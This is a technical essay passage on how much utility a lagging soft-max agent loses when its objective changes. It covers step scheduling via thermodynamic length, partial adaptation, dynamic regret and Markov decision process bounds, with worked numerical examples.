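The N-step loss includes each change in utility once, in the step when it occurs. At step 2 of 4, for instance, the agent's gain includes the second quarter of ΔU but not the first, although both affect the current utility of its action. This way of counting comes from physics, where the corresponding quantity is the work done on a system when outside conditions change.

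Another reasonable way to measure the loss is to count the full utility at each step. A shopkeeper whose prices lag behind demand, for example, earns the full profit from the current prices every day, not only the latest change in that profit. For such an agent, the natural loss at step t is the difference in expected U_t between p_t and p_{t−1}. These losses add up to a form of dynamic regret, the total loss against an agent that always uses the best policy for the current objective.

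When U₀ is the same for all actions, the shortfall at step t is (t/N)[g(t/N) − g((t−1)/N)]. Summing over the steps and rearranging gives

total shortfall = U_diss(N) + D(p₁‖p₀)/β

where p₁ is the final policy, as in the one-step model. In the example, the last term is 0.69. The total shortfall is 3.49 for an abrupt change, 1.19 for four steps and 0.70 for a hundred. It never goes below 0.69, however slowly the objective moves. The shortfall in a typical step shrinks as 1/N, but there are N steps in which to incur it.

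So a gradual change is still better for this agent than an abrupt one, but most of the benefit comes early, and the 1/N law applies to the agent's average shortfall per step, not to its total shortfall. Whether slow change nearly eliminates the loss from lag depends on whether the agent receives utility once for each change or again at every step.

### Learning from data in batches

The N-step loss is the right total for learners that are scored on each new item only once, when it arrives. Grau-Moya and colleagues give the example of Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it as data come in. Here the hypotheses correspond to actions and the learner's beliefs to the policy. The utility of a hypothesis is its log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the data's probability under that hypothesis. With this utility, the soft-max update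 at β = 1 is Bayes' rule.

In their simulation, the learner estimates the mean of a normal distribution from 100 data points. The true mean is 5 and the variance is 4. The learner takes the data in batches of 100, 50, 25, 20, 10, 5, 2 or 1, and updates its beliefs after each batch. Its surprise at a batch is the batch's negative log-likelihood, averaged over the beliefs the learner held just before seeing it. These beliefs lag one batch behind the data, just as the agent's policy lags one step behind the objective.

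The free energy difference here is the logarithm of the probability that the learner's initial beliefs gave to the whole data set, so it doesn't depend on batch size. Dissipated utility is the total surprise plus this constant, so the two rise and fall together. Grau-Moya and colleagues find that both are highest when the learner takes all the data at once and much lower when it takes them in small batches.

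For example, suppose the learner initially believes that the mean is around 0, with a variance of 1. Averaged over possible data sets, its loss is about 312 if it updates once on all 100 points and about 3.4 if it updates after each point. The ratio is about 90, close to what the 1/N law would suggest. Both learners finish with the same beliefs, but the one that updates after each point spends much less time predicting data from beliefs it could already have corrected.

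Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that a system that acquires data slowly will have less surprise. This is usually right, but the condition on detours applies here too, because successive data points can move the estimate in different directions. Suppose the learner starts with a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, and receives two points, 9 and 1. If it updates on both at once, its estimate stays at 5 and its loss is 0.05. If it updates on one at a time, the 9 raises the estimate to 5.8 just before the 1 arrives, and the loss is 0.90.

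Such accidents matter much less over many points from the same source. Even if the learner's initial estimate is exactly right, so that early data can only pull it away from the truth, taking 100 points one at a time instead of all at once reduces its average loss from 11.4 to 1.7. The loss falls because the learner grows more confident with each point, giving less weight to values of the mean that would have predicted the next one badly.

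## How should a planned change of objective be spread out?

Splitting the change in the example into four equal steps cut the loss from 2.81 to 0.50. Making the early steps smaller can reduce the loss further without adding any steps. The rule for spacing them comes from *Quasistatic processes as step equilibrations* (Nulton, Salamon and colleagues, 1985), which works out how to take a physical system from one state to another in a fixed number of steps with the least waste.

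Their example is a glass of water that has to warm from 20 °C to 50 °C. It could go straight into a room at 50 °C, or it could warm up fully in a room at 35 °C, then in one at 40 °C, and finally in the one at 50 °C. The water ends up the same either way, but using three rooms wastes less because most of the heat comes from cooler rooms. If the water's heat capacity is constant, the three rooms produce about 40% as much entropy (the physicist's measure of waste) as the single room. Rooms at 30, 40 and 50 °C would reduce this to 34%, so the rooms' temperatures matter as well as their number.

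For the lagging agent, the rooms represent the successive objectives, and the water's temperature represents the policy. The planner chooses what fraction λ of ΔU has been introduced after each of the N steps. As before, the agent acts one step late and then updates fully.

### Thermodynamic length

As before, the planner needs to measure the distance between two policies by how easily an observer could tell them apart in order to space the steps well.

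Fisher information expresses this for neighbouring policies. It measures how much a single observed action reveals about λ:

I(λ) = Σ p_λ(x) [ d log p_λ(x) / dλ ]²

For a soft-max policy, the derivative in the brackets is β times the amount by which ΔU(x) exceeds its average under p_λ. The Fisher information is therefore β² times the variance of ΔU under the current policy. Its square root, added up along the way, is the thermodynamic length:

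L = ∫ √I(λ) dλ = β ∫ (standard deviation of ΔU under p_λ) dλ, with λ running from 0 to 1

*Measuring thermodynamic length* (Crooks, 2007) describes this length as a count of the natural fluctuations along the path. *Thermodynamic control* (Deffner and Bonança, 2020) identifies it with an older statistical distance that measures how distinguishable two distributions are. An observer who sees n independent actions, where n is large, can at best locate the policy along the path to within about 1/√n units of length, which is 0.1 units after 100 actions. The whole path in the example is 1.51 units long at β = 1.

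### Why the steps should have equal length

When two policies are close together, the KL divergence between them is about half the square of the length ℓ that separates them. If step t has length ℓ_t, the total loss is therefore about

U_diss ≈ (1/2β) (ℓ₁² + ℓ₂² + … + ℓ_N²)

The planner can move the stops but can't change the total length, L. So the task is to divide a fixed length into N pieces so that the sum of their squares is as small as possible. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality settles this, and here it follows from an identity that anyone can check by multiplying out:

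N (ℓ₁² + … + ℓ_N²) − L² = the sum of (ℓ_s − ℓ_t)² over all pairs of steps

The right side can't be negative, and it is zero only when all the pieces are equal. The sum of squares is therefore at least L²/N, and the least possible loss for many small steps is

L² / 2N, divided by β to put it in units of utility

Doubling the length of the path therefore quadruples the loss.

The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to heat. *Operational Meaning of Classical Fidelity and Path Length in Kubo–Mori–Bogoliubov Fisher Geometry* (Diósi, 2025) obtains the same minimum for a sequence of arbitrary probability distributions. *Optimised Annealed Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (Syed, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues, 2024) obtains it for a statistical method that starts with random samples from an easy distribution and moves them through intermediate distributions to a difficult one. The total KL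 divergence between steps is smallest when the steps have equal length. Syed and colleagues estimate the lengths from the sampler's own output, since they aren't known in advance. Nulton and colleagues mention keeping a code suited to a changing communication channel, an application even closer to the lagging agent.

### Small steps first

In the example, equal steps in utility differ greatly in length. The standard deviation of ΔU is 3.5 while the agent chooses by coin toss, and 0.21 by the end, when it almost always chooses b. The first quarter of the change in utility covers 52% of the length, and the last quarter covers 6%.

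The planner should therefore start with small steps and finish with a large one. With N = 4 and β = 1, the two schedules compare as follows.

| Step | Equal utility: share of change in place | Loss | Equal length: share of change in place | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.342 | 11% | 0.073 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.129 | 24% | 0.077 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.027 | 43% | 0.086 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.005 | 100% | 0.141 |
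| Total | | 0.50 | | 0.38 |

Small early steps help because the agent is least prepared at the start, when it chooses b only half the time. Even a step of 11% of the full change is enough to make it choose b 68% of the time, and after 43% of the change it chooses b 95% of the time. The remaining 57% can then be made in one step with little loss of expected utility, because a larger advantage for b hardly changes how often the agent should choose it.

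The formula L²/2N gives a loss of 0.29 for four steps, which is too low because these steps are not small. It quickly becomes more accurate as steps are added. With a hundred steps, the loss is 0.0115 for steps of equal length, within 1% of the formula, and 0.0176 for steps of equal utility. To bring the loss below 0.1, the planner needs 13 steps of equal length or 19 of equal utility.

The gain from using unequal steps instead of equal ones depends on how much the fluctuations vary along the path. Large and Sivak (2018), in *Optimal discrete control*, consider a particle held by a spring-like force whose centre moves in jumps. The fluctuations are the same everywhere along this path, so equal jumps are already optimal.

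### When the steps are few

Equal length is only the right rule when every step is small. Nulton and colleagues also derive a condition that the best schedule must meet whatever the size of its steps. Using g(λ), the expected value of ΔU under the policy for λ, it becomes

(λ_{t+1} − λ_t) × (slope of g at λ_t) = g(λ_t) − g(λ_{t−1})

If the planner moves one stop slightly later, the agent's next policy will be a little better adapted, which raises its gain throughout the following step. But the agent also has to act on its previous policy for slightly more of the change. At the best stop, the benefit (the left side) equals the loss (the right side).

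In the example, this puts the stops at 13%, 29% and 51% of the change and reduces the loss from 0.38 to 0.36, which is hardly worth the trouble. The difference is large for a more precise agent. At β = 5, four equal utility steps lose 0.74, four equal-length steps lose 0.29, and the best four lose 0.11.

The equal-length rule can even do worse than equal utility steps. Take the earlier agent with β = 20, which should switch actions when 40% of the change has arrived. If the planner can make only one stop on the way, the equal-length rule puts it at 40%. That is too early, because the agent is still indifferent when it updates, so it chooses between the two actions with equal probability for the remaining 60% of the change and loses 0.30. The best stop is at 51%, just after the agent's preference has clearly reversed, and reduces the loss to 0.16. The halfway stop in the last section was almost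 identical to this one.

L²/2N is also not a strict minimum when steps are large. Suppose the example runs in reverse, so the agent starts with a strong preference for b and ends with a coin toss. The path has the same length, so the formula still gives 1.14 for a single jump, but the agent loses only 0.69. If it goes back through the same intermediate policies in four steps, it loses 0.24, also less than the formula's 0.29. Large and Sivak trace this kind of asymmetry to the KL divergence and note that it disappears as the steps become small. A planner with only a few steps should therefore calculate the actual losses and treat the formula as a rough guide.

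### Choosing the route as well as the stops

So far the objective has moved in a straight line from U₀ to U_N, and the planner has chosen only where to stop. A planner who can also set the intermediate objectives freely may find a shorter route. Diósi gives the least possible loss for any route. In the agent's terms it is

(2/N) (arccos F)², divided by β, where F = Σ √( p₀(x) p_N(x) )

F is 1 when the first and last policies are identical and 0 when they have no actions in common.

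Leaving the straight line between the old and new objectives makes no difference with two actions, because there is only one path from one policy to the other. With three actions, it can roughly halve the loss. Suppose the value of a falls from 10 to 0, the value of b rises from 0 to 10, and a compromise action c stays at 7 throughout. On the straight line, a and b are both worth 5 at the halfway point, so at β = 1 the agent chooses c 79% of the time and has to move from a to c and then to b. The least loss along this route is about 9.1/N for large N. The most direct route between the policies reduces this to about 4.6/N, but the planner would have to lower the value of c to about 3.4 by the halfway point and then restore it.

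This saving may not make the agent better off. Dissipated utility counts only changes in utility, so the temporary fall in c's value cancels out of the total. An agent that depends on the full utility of its actions could easily be worse off, because c is its best compromise and is worth less during that time.

Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula*, apply the same geometry to software agents that learn from a reward their trainer gradually changes. They argue that the common practice of moving the reward in a straight line at constant speed is best only if a given change in the reward is equally hard to adapt to everywhere. In a small grid world with two adjustable rewards, the best route bends around the region where the two are equal. Their definition of length also accounts for how long fluctuations last, and they leave its exact relation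 to standard measures of regret for future work.

### If the agent has not finished adapting

The equal-length rule assumes that the agent has fully caught up before each new step. Large and Sivak study physical systems that spend only a limited time at each stage, so the lag left over from one step adds to the loss in the next. This extra loss grows with the size of both steps and shrinks with more time between them.

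The planner now has to divide up time as well as distance. When the total time is long, the best schedule gives each stage time in proportion to how slowly the system adapts there, as Nulton and colleagues had also found. Large and Sivak tested such schedules numerically on a particle dragged over a row of energy barriers. Adjusting the timing helped most when the particle had about twice its typical adaptation time at each stage. It made no difference when stages were very short or when they were long enough for the particle to settle anyway. Choosing both the stops and the timing cut the predicted loss by more than half when there were few steps and little time.

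With few steps, the best schedules also jumped over the barriers instead of stopping near them, where fluctuations were large and adaptation was slow. This resembles the stop at 51% in the example above, which took the agent past the point of indifference.

Slow adaptation also limits how many steps are worth having. Nulton and colleagues argue that a step isn't meaningful if it lasts less than one adaptation time. If the agent takes time ε to adapt and the whole change must happen within time τ, there can be at most about τ/ε useful steps, and the loss can't fall much below εL²/(2βτ). When time is short, faster adaptation lowers this limit, but dividing the change into smaller steps does not.

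Large and Sivak's formula is an approximation that holds when stages are long compared with the adaptation time, so it is least reliable for the slowest agents. Smooth schedules may not be best for them. According to *Minimal dissipation in processes far from equilibrium* (Bonança and Deffner, 2018), the best way to drive even simple systems can include sudden steps and sharp spikes.

### Who judges the loss?

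All of these schedules score the agent at each step against the objective in force at that step, which is fair if the objective actually changes in stages. If a coach gives the dart player slightly stronger prism glasses each week, the player needs only a small correction each time, and each throw is scored under the glasses the player is wearing. But if the player wears full-strength glasses from the first day and the coach allows only a quarter of the correction each week, the player misses the board for weeks.

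In the second situation, the final objective is the right yardstick from the start. When the agent acts on p_{t−1}, its loss is then D(p_{t−1}‖p_N)/β instead of D(p_{t−1}‖p_t)/β. For the example at β = 1, the totals are:

| Schedule | Loss by the current objective | Loss by the final objective |
|---|---|---|
| One jump | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Four equal utility steps | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Four equal-length steps | 0.38 | 5.20 |
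| Best four steps by the current objective | 0.36 | 4.73 |

Judged by the final objective, no schedule loses less than a single jump. The agent's first action comes from p₀ and loses 2.81 under every schedule. After a jump, the agent updates and loses nothing more, while under any gradual schedule it keeps acting on policies that are worse than p_N. Small early steps increase the loss because they keep the agent close to its old policy for longer. The conclusion still holds when the penalty for updating is left out. In expected utility alone, four equal utility steps fall short by 4.75 and the jump by 3.49.

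The best schedule depends on which objective the planner uses, not on whether utility arrives once or at every step. If the agent receives the full current utility at each step, its total shortfall is still the dissipated utility plus 0.69, however the planner spaces the steps, so the same schedule remains best. Making the steps equal in length then reduces the total shortfall from 1.19 to 1.06.

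The two measures of loss can also matter to different people. Suppose a regulator tightens a pollution limit over four years, although the pollutant is equally harmful throughout. This is easier than a sudden ban for a factory that only has to meet each year's limit. But the final limit was right from the start for the people who live nearby, and every extra stage prolongs their exposure. If the agent in the example acted once per step, a hundred equal utility steps would reduce its loss measured by the current objective to 0.018 and raise its loss measured by the final objective to about 47.

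## What if the policy needs several steps to catch up?

So far, the agent has always caught up completely one step after each change, but few learners are that quick. The dart player with new prism glasses needs many throws to correct their aim, and misses by a little less each time. A slower agent loses more, but how much more depends on how we count the loss.

### Counting a loss once or in every period

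The agent takes one action per period. As before, the loss that Grau-Moya and Braun calculate counts each change in utility once, when it happens, while dynamic regret counts the agent's whole shortfall in every period.

For a lag of one period, the two totals differ only by the fall in the policy's entropy (a measure of how random it is), divided by β. In the two-action example, this difference accounts for the extra 0.69 in the total shortfall, because the agent went from choosing both actions equally often to almost always choosing one. If the policy ends up as random as it began, the totals are equal.

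With longer lags, counting the loss once per change can give a very different total from counting it in every period. Suppose one agent adapts in the period after an abrupt change and another never adapts. If the loss is counted only once, both agents lose the same amount. This is reasonable for someone whose payoff from each change comes only once, but not for a dart player who keeps missing the board. The figures below therefore count the loss in every period unless otherwise noted.

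### A moving target

Suppose the agent chooses a point x on a line, and its utility is −(x − μ)², where μ is the position of a target. Grau-Moya and colleagues use this utility for a person who moves their hand to steer a dot on a screen. With no initial preference, the soft-max policy is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1/(2β). If the target has moved and the policy's mean is still at m, the expected utility is

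−(m − μ)² − 1/(2β)

The last term comes from the agent's imprecision. An agent that has caught up has the same term, so it cancels, and the loss in each period is the squared distance between the target and the policy's mean, whatever β is. Dissipated utility gives the same figure, because the KL divergence between the two policies is β(m − μ)².

Now let the target move by a total of Δ, and suppose the agent always acts on the policy that was right k periods ago. If the target jumps, the agent misses by Δ for k periods and loses kΔ². If the target moves in N equal steps, one per period, the agent soon trails it by k steps, a distance of kΔ/N. Squaring that and adding it up over N periods gives a loss of about

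k²Δ²/N

when N is much larger than k. (The exact total, for any N of at least k, is smaller by (k³ − k)Δ²/(3N²), mainly because the agent takes a few periods to fall the full distance behind.) Doubling the lag doubles the loss from a jump but roughly quadruples the loss from a slow change.

### Closing part of the gap each period

A fixed lag is a good description of an agent that waits for old information and then acts on it. Someone who corrects their aim after each throw is more like an agent that closes a fraction a of the remaining gap in each period. After a jump, such an agent misses by Δ, then (1 − a)Δ, then (1 − a)²Δ, and so on. The squares form a geometric series, which adds up to

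Δ² / (1 − (1 − a)²)

If the target moves gradually, the gap grows until the agent closes as much of it in each period as the target adds. This happens when the gap is Δ/(Na), so the total loss is about

Δ²/(Na²)

when the change lasts much longer than 1/a periods. For Δ = 1 and a = 0.2, the agent loses 2.78 if the target jumps and 0.24 if it takes 100 periods. The table compares this agent with one that has a fixed lag of five periods.

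| Periods the target takes to move | Loss with a lag of five periods | Loss when closing 20% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.78 |
| 5 | 3.40 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

When the target moves slowly, an agent that closes 20% of the gap each period does about as well as one that lags by five periods, since both trail the target by about five steps. After a jump, the agent that closes 20% does better because it starts adapting at once. Making the change gradual doesn't help either agent much if the change takes only about as long as the agent needs to adapt. Spreading it over five periods instead of one reduces the loss by about 30% for both.

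If the target keeps moving by v per period, the agent loses about (v/a)² every period, so an agent that adapts twice as fast loses a quarter as much.

### Duration matters more than the number of steps

The loss from ten steps depends heavily on how far apart they are. If they come in ten consecutive periods, the agent with a = 0.2 loses 1.51. If they come ten periods apart, the agent closes nearly 90% of each gap before the next step and loses only 0.34. Splitting the change into a hundred smaller steps over the same 100 periods reduces the loss to 0.24, so most of the benefit comes from the time between steps.

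Counting each change only once leads to the same conclusion. Large and Sivak solve the moving target exactly for a physical particle that has only partly settled before each step. Translated into the agent's terms, their result for a long series of equal steps is about

(2 − a)Δ²/(aN)

If the policy closes only a fraction a of the gap in each step, the loss still falls as 1/N, but it is (2 − a)/a times as large as with full adaptation. This factor is 2.2 when each step lasts one relaxation time, the time it takes the gap to shrink to 37% of its size. It is 9 when a = 0.2.

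If an agent closes a fixed fraction a of the gap each period, the ratio between the two totals is the same however the target moves. The loss counted once in a period is the squared gap minus what it would have been if the target had stayed still. In that case, the gap would have been (1 − a) times the previous one, so summing over all periods gives 1 − (1 − a)² times the full loss. For a = 0.2, that is 36% of the full loss, or a total of 1 for the jump and 0.086 for the slow change.

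In this example, the schedule that minimises one total therefore also minimises the other. This matters for methods like that of Adamczyk and colleagues, who plan changes in a software agent's reward by counting each change once. Their formula assumes the reward changes slowly compared with the time the agent needs to adapt, so it doesn't cover jumps. With a fixed lag, the ratio of the loss counted once to the full loss isn't constant. At a lag of five, it is 20% after a jump and 36% when the target takes 100 periods to move.

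### When slow change saves nothing

The square in these formulas comes from the utility function, −(x − μ)², which is almost flat near its peak, so small errors do very little harm. If utility is instead −|x − μ|, which falls in a straight line on both sides, and the agent acts without noise, a lag of k periods leads to a loss of kΔ. The loss is the same however slowly the target moves, because each small movement keeps the agent off target by that amount for k periods. One example is a shop that loses a fixed sum for every item it orders too many or too few.

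The same distinction appears in research on online learning, where an agent chooses repeatedly and sees the consequences afterwards. Older bounds on dynamic regret use the path-length, the total distance the best action moves, which is Δ whether it moves all at once or gradually. *Improved Dynamic Regret for Non-degenerate Functions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) instead uses the sum of the squared movements, which is Δ² for a single jump and Δ²/N for N equal steps.

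They consider losses that are smooth and curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola. In each period, the agent takes several gradient steps on the latest loss function, until its distance from the best action has at least halved. Its dynamic regret is then at most proportional to the sum of the best action's squared movements, provided the best action is never at the edge of the allowed range. For the moving target, their bound is 4Δ²/N if the agent starts on target, which equals Δ²/(Na²) with a = 1/2.

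Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can do better in general by more than a constant factor. Even an agent that found the exact optimum for each period's loss function would gain no more than that, because it would still be one period late.

Long delays in feedback are common in practice. An advertiser, for instance, may not know for some time whether a user will click on an ad. Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization*, analyse a learner that receives each piece of feedback after an arbitrary delay. It runs several gradient learners with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that have done well. Its dynamic regret is at most of the order of

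√( d T (P + 1) )

where d is the average delay, T is the number of periods and P is the path-length. When all delays are equal, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

Quadrupling the delay only doubles this bound, whereas quadrupling the lag multiplies the loss from a slow-moving target by about 16. The two results are compatible because the bound must hold even for the hardest convex losses, which an opponent may choose. It grows with the square root of T even if the best action never moves and feedback is prompt. The bound is much larger than the moving target requires, so it is little help in predicting how an agent with a well-behaved objective would fare.

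### How adaptation stops partway

So far we have treated the fraction a as just a number. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe several procedures that approach the soft-max policy, and if the agent stops early, the policy it ends up with depends on which procedure it used.

Take the agent that draws candidates from its old policy until one passes a test against a target value T. Each try succeeds with probability Z/exp(βT). If the agent has to act after k tries, the chance that all of them have failed is

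q = (1 − Z/exp(βT))^k

In that case, the agent falls back on a fresh draw from its old policy, p₀. Otherwise it draws from p₁, the correct policy for the new objective, so its overall policy is the mixture (1 − q)p₁ + qp₀.

An agent that has a 20% chance each period of switching completely to the current target loses more, in expectation, than one that closes 20% of the gap each period, even though their average positions are the same. When the probability that the first agent is still on the old policy is q, its expected loss is qΔ². The second agent is then qΔ from the target and loses only q²Δ². After a jump of Δ = 1, the total expected loss is 5 for the first agent and 2.78 for the second. If the target moves the same distance gradually over 100 periods, the totals are 0.43 and 0.24.

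The same is true of a group in which a fifth of the remaining laggards switch each period. Anyone who saw only the group's average position would underestimate its loss.

Drawing candidates until one passes also requires a ceiling on how much any action can gain. The moving target has no such ceiling, because the gain keeps growing for points further along the line in the direction of the move. For this method to work, the agent's actions would have to be limited to a range, such as the width of the dartboard.

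Metropolis–Hastings sampling doesn't need a ceiling. The agent keeps one current candidate and compares it with a new one. It switches if the new one is better, and otherwise switches with a probability that shrinks exponentially the worse the new one is. If the new candidates come from the old policy and there are only two actions, k comparisons produce exactly the same mixture as k tries with T set to the best gain available, but the agent doesn't need to know that gain in advance.

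*Algorithmic Decision Processes* (Baldassi, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar procedure as a general model of choice. The agent compares options in pairs because its working memory is too limited to weigh them all at once. The comparisons may contain errors, and a stopping number, which can be random, limits how many the agent makes. When every comparison is noisy, the choices approach the soft-max rule as this limit increases. Baldassi and colleagues take the limit as given and leave deriving it from the decision problem to future work.

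The agent can also draw new candidates from near its current position, as in Grau-Moya and colleagues' simulation of the hand and the dot. The target jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through 80 trials, and the candidates are typically about 0.1 away from the current position. Only half of them lie in the right direction, so the agent advances by at most about 0.04 per trial on average. This is consistent with the few dozen trials the agent takes to adapt in the simulation. The simulation also shows hysteresis, meaning that the agent's path back differs from its path out.

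A limit on speed makes large jumps particularly harmful. An agent that moves 0.04 per period loses 8.8 after a jump of 1 and 69 after a jump of 2, almost eight times as much. For an agent that closes a fixed fraction of the gap each period, doubling the jump only quadruples the loss.

Noisy gradient dynamics do close a fixed fraction. The agent's candidate action drifts uphill in utility while random noise shakes it:

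dx/dt = α dU/dx + αξ(t)

Here α is the learning rate and ξ is white noise of strength D, with correlation 2Dδ(t − t′). For the moving target, the average gap shrinks as exp(−2αt), so a = 1 − exp(−2α) if each period lasts one unit of time. A learning rate of about 0.11 gives a = 0.2, the value used above.

The candidate's variance settles at αD/2, which corresponds to a precision of β = 1/(αD). A learner of this kind becomes less precise as its learning rate α rises, because α multiplies the noise as well as the slope. Grau-Moya and colleagues write that a higher learning rate raises precision, but their equation implies the opposite. This loss of precision is one possible reason to adapt slowly on purpose.

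### Thinking before acting

An agent that can adapt before it acts loses less even in the first period, and loses nothing if it has time to close the whole gap. If it closes a fraction a of the gap before each action rather than after, every gap is multiplied by 1 − a. For a = 0.2, this reduces the loss after a jump from 2.78 to 1.78, and the loss over 100 periods from 0.24 to 0.15.

The earlier formula, D(p̃‖p₁)/β, also accounts for the effort of thinking. Here p̃ is the policy the agent has reached when time runs out.

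The two-action example shows how much a few tries help. The agent starts out choosing each action with equal probability, learns that the utilities have changed by (−2, 5), and draws candidates with T = 5.

| Tries before acting | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 2.81 | 3.36 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.19 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

Setting T too high does more damage under a deadline than with unlimited time. With three tries at β = 1, raising T from 5 to 6 increases the chance of falling back on the coin toss from 12% to 54%.

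Grau-Moya and colleagues simulated a larger problem of this kind, based on a laboratory task for measuring reaction times. Eight light bulbs come on at different brightnesses, and the agent has a limited time to choose the brightest. Before each trial, its probabilities reset to equal for all eight bulbs. The precision β represents how well it can tell the brightnesses apart, and it can consider k candidates before the deadline.

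The agent's net utility rose with more candidates, and the loss was greatest when β was high and k was small. Grau-Moya and colleagues explain that a very precise agent could gain a lot but has too few samples to do so. As with the one-step loss, part of this effect comes from the benchmark, because ΔF rises with β.

High precision also makes the search harder. When β is close to zero, the agent accepts almost any bulb, so one try is usually enough. When β is very high, it accepts only the brightest, and each try has a 1 in 8 chance of success. After five tries, it would still have to choose at random 51% of the time.

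The number of tries needed to keep the chance of failure below some level δ follows from a formula in Ortega and colleagues:

log δ / log(1 − s), rounded up

where s is the chance that a single try succeeds. For a 1% chance of failure, the very precise agent needs 35 tries with the eight bulbs, compared with seven for the agent with two actions at β = 1. The tries don't have to come one after another, because the agent can draw many candidates at once and take any that pass. If it could test all 35 bulbs' worth of candidates in parallel, it would need only as much time as a single try takes.

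## How large can the loss be when actions have lasting consequences?

So far, a lagging agent has lost utility only on the actions it took before updating. Once it updated, it was as well placed as if it had never lagged. But many decisions have effects that last beyond the update. A shop manager who places a large order just before prices fall still has the stock after hearing the news, and a walker who sets off the wrong way has to walk back.

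### Markov decision processes

The standard model of actions with lasting consequences is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action a in a state s, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). A policy π now determines how the agent acts in every state. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. The objective changes when the reward function r changes. If γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so each decision is a single choice like those in the earlier sections.

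An agent starts on the fifth square from the left in a corridor of ten squares, four steps from the left end and five from the right. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either end. With γ = 0.9, the goal has a value to the agent of 0.9⁴ = 0.656 if it is at the left end and 0.9⁵ = 0.590 if it is at the right.

### A bound on the loss

Suppose no reward changes by more than ε. The value of any fixed policy then changes by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which adds up to ε/(1 − γ). Let π₀ be the best policy for the old rewards and π₁ the best for the new ones. Under the old rewards, π₁ is no better than π₀. The change can raise the value of π₁ by at most ε/(1 − γ) and lower the value of π₀ by at most the same amount. Under the new rewards, therefore,

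value of π₁ − value of π₀ ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove this bound and use it to work out how well an agent can do on a new task before practising it. They treat each reward as a weighted sum of features, such as food and water, whose weights shift as an animal gets hungry or thirsty. For each policy, the agent learns successor features, which are the discounted amounts of each feature the policy is expected to collect. Multiplying these amounts by the new weights and adding the results gives the policy's value under the new objective, so the agent doesn't have to rerun the policy.

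Their agent keeps a policy for every objective it has had. In each state, it takes the action with the highest estimated value under any of these policies. Its loss is at most 2φd/(1 − γ), plus an allowance for estimation errors, where d is the distance between the new weights and the nearest old ones, and φ is the largest size the features can have in one step. The agent can therefore lose little from a large change, as long as the new objective resembles one it had long ago. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, 2019) extends the guarantees to tasks whose rewards are not exact combinations of the features.

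In one of the 2016 experiments, the agent moved through four rooms collecting objects over 250 tasks, and the objects' rewards changed every 20,000 steps. It collected more than twice as much reward as an agent that reused its old policies in a simpler way, which collected about twice as much as one that relearned each task from scratch. All the agents received a signal when the rewards changed, so the results don't include any loss from noticing the change late.

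The loss can equal the bound. Suppose two actions had equal rewards, and then the reward for the one the agent chooses falls by ε while the reward for the other rises by ε. An agent that never updates its policy loses 2ε at every step, for a total discounted loss of 2ε/(1 − γ).

The bound is usually loose, though. If every reward rises by ε, the old policy is still the best and the agent loses nothing. The bound also treats the largest change as if the agent met it at every step. When the goal in the corridor moves from one end to the other, ε is 1 and the bound is 20, although the agent can lose at most 0.590. In the four-room experiment, γ was 0.95, so the bound is 40ε. If an object's reward rises from −1 to 1, ε is 2 and the bound is 80, but no policy could collect more than 13 in an episode.

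A tighter bound counts only the changes that the two policies would encounter. In the corridor, π₁ gains 0.590 from the change and π₀ loses 0.656, so the loss is at most 1.247.

### If the objective changes only between episodes

Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that their theory can also cover sequences of actions, by treating the choice of a whole trajectory, such as a route through a maze, as a single action. The utility function has to stay fixed while the agent carries out the trajectory.

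This applies directly if the agent's actions alone determine where it goes. If chance also plays a part, the soft-max formula gives extra probability to lucky trajectories, which an agent cannot simply choose. The 1/N ceiling on the loss from a gradual change doesn't depend on that formula.

Suppose the rewards change linearly from old to new, and let λ again be the fraction of the change that has happened. The value of a fixed policy π is then linear in λ. Its slope, g(π), is the expected discounted sum of new reward minus old reward at each step under π. The optimal value at each λ is the maximum of these linear functions over all policies, so it is convex in λ.

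Now suppose the change comes in N equal steps, one per episode, and the agent replaces its policy between episodes. In episode t, it acts on π_{t−1}, the best policy for the previous episode's rewards. At the start of the step, the line for π_t is no higher than the line for π_{t−1}. By the end, it can have gained at most [g(π_t) − g(π_{t−1})]/N on it, so the agent can lose no more than that. Adding up the episodes cancels all the slopes except the first and the last:

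total loss ≤ [g(π_N) − g(π₀)] / N

This is the same kind of upper limit as for single choices. It also applies to an agent of limited precision, because subtracting a fixed penalty from each policy's value lowers its line without changing its slope.

Suppose the left goal's worth in the corridor falls from 1 to 0 while the right goal's rises from 0 to 1. The slopes differ by 1.247, as in the closer estimate above.

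| N | Total loss | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.590 | 1.247 |
| 2 | 0.590 | 0.623 |
| 4 | 0.279 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.012 |

The agent should switch ends when about 53% of the change has arrived, and it loses utility only in the episode when the change reaches that point. Updating in two steps is no better than updating in one here because the halfway update comes slightly too early.

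### If the objective wanders

The 1/N ceiling depends on the rewards moving steadily in one direction. If they go back and forth, the bound 2ε/(1 − γ) still applies to each step, so the total loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the total movement, which is the sum of each step's largest reward change. Making the steps smaller doesn't necessarily reduce the loss.

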